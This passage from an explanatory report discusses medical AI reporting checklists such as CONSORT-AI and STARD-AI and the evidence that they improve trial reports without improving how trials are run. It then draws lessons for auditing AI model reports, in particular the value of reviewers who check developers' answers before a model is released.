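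| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that develop or test a model for predicting a diagnosis or outcome | How well the model works for different groups of people; how users should deal with poor inputs |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of how accurately an AI tool detects a condition | Where the data came from and how the researchers divided them for training and testing; possible bias |

A report of the X-ray trial that followed CONSORT-AI would state that the hospital used version 3.1 of the program throughout, that the program rejected 40 blurred images, which a doctor read without it, and that most of the cancers it missed were small ones behind the heart. A reader at another hospital could then judge whether its older X-ray machines would cause more rejections. CONSORT-AI extends the 2010 version of CONSORT, and CONSORT 2025 recommends continuing to use the existing extensions until they can be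 aligned with the new version.

Published trials of medical AI have often omitted details required by the CONSORT-AI reporting checklist. In 2022, Plana and colleagues reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care and found that none met every item. Trial investigators had not assessed poor or unavailable inputs in 38 trials (93%), and had not analysed the program's errors in 38.

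Two years later, Martindale and colleagues reached a more encouraging result. In 65 trials of medical AI, the median report met 90% of the checklist. But reports often left out the same few items, including the version of the algorithm. Without it, readers can't tell whether the product on sale is the one the researchers tested. The high median is also weak evidence that the checklist works, since only ten of the 65 reports mentioned using it and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it.

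Nobody seems to have tested any of the three AI checklists in a randomised trial. The best available evidence is the results for CONSORT and ARRIVE, which suggest that adding AI items to a form will achieve little unless someone checks the answers.

### Reporting an experiment and running it well

Allocation concealment shows why a better report does not mean a better trial. Suppose the nurse who enrols patients in the X-ray trial can see that the next one will get the AI reading. If she trusts the program, she might wait for a patient who looks seriously ill. The AI group would then contain more people with cancer, so the program would appear to find more cancers than doctors alone. Concealment prevents this by hiding the next assignment until the patient has joined.

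CONSORT calls for trial reports to describe how the researchers concealed the assignments and whether the people enrolling patients had access to the list. A report stating that the list was on the ward noticeboard would fully meet this requirement and reveal a serious flaw. A missing description is harder to interpret. Srinivasan and colleagues found a description in 16% of reports, but some of the other 84% of trials may also have concealed the assignments. *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully* lists the possible reasons for a missing detail: an accidental omission, a mistake in the research itself, or a cover-up.

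This makes it difficult to learn from published papers whether trials have got better. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* used a machine-learning tool to estimate the risk of bias in trials published between 1966 and 2018. The risk from poor allocation concealment fell from 63% to 51%, but these estimates could be based only on what the trial reports described. If 80 of every 100 trials had properly concealed their assignments throughout the period, and the number whose reports described this had risen from 37 to 49, the measured risk would have fallen from 63% to 51% with no change in how anyone ran a trial.

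The randomised trials of checklists can't answer the question either, because researchers almost always received the checklist after their research was over. In Hair's trial, 29% of the papers in the control group stated whether animals had been assigned to groups at random, compared with 42% in the checklist group. The checklist can't have led anyone to randomise more animals, since the experiments were already finished. Cobo and colleagues also scored the quality of the report, not of the research. Authors in that trial followed the checklist reviewer's suggestions less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers, perhaps because it was too late to take some of the missing steps. Cobo and colleagues concluded that researchers need to know about the checklist before they begin.

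A checklist could still improve later research, because authors who know that a journal will ask about concealment, for example, may plan for it next time. None of these trials followed authors to their next study.

### What carries over to AI audits

A journal can withhold publication until authors answer, which most readers of AI reports cannot do. In the trial by Blanco and colleagues, all the authors whom the journal asked for revisions sent them in on time. An AI company publishes a model report on its own website when it chooses, and researchers scored three such reports against STREAM after they were already published.

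Some organisations have a similar power. A conference can reject a paper, although its reviewers are as busy as those Speich and colleagues emailed. A city can refuse to buy software until the vendor replaces "high accuracy" with a number. The EU's AI Office can demand missing information from developers and restrict a model's sale. The medical trials suggest that each should spend money on a person who checks the answers against the evidence and writes back with specific requests, rather than on a longer form.

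Checking reports against a checklist should also be more practical for the most advanced AI models than for medical papers. At the student's pace of about 11 minutes per item, checking a report against STREAM's 28 criteria would take roughly five hours. Even if a technical report took four times as long, that would be half a week's work for a model that may have millions of users. Testing whether the report was true would take far more time and access.

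The checkers would need questions they can answer consistently. Hair and colleagues had two people score every paper on 108 detailed questions. Agreement was excellent on whether the title named the species (kappa 0.90), but no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test (kappa −0.03). Audit questions such as whether a control is "effective" or a sample "adequate" are probably more like the unit-of-analysis question. Hair and colleagues recommend using fewer items and testing how well assessors agree while the guideline is still in development.

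Checklists have an advantage in AI evaluation because benchmarks are easier to repeat than medical trials. A doctor who forgot to conceal the treatment assignments can't enrol the same patients again, but a developer who forgot to record the uncertainty of a benchmark score can often run the benchmark five more times in a day. A checker's request could therefore improve the test as well as its description. This would work only if the checker asked before the model's release, while the company still had a reason to wait for the answer.
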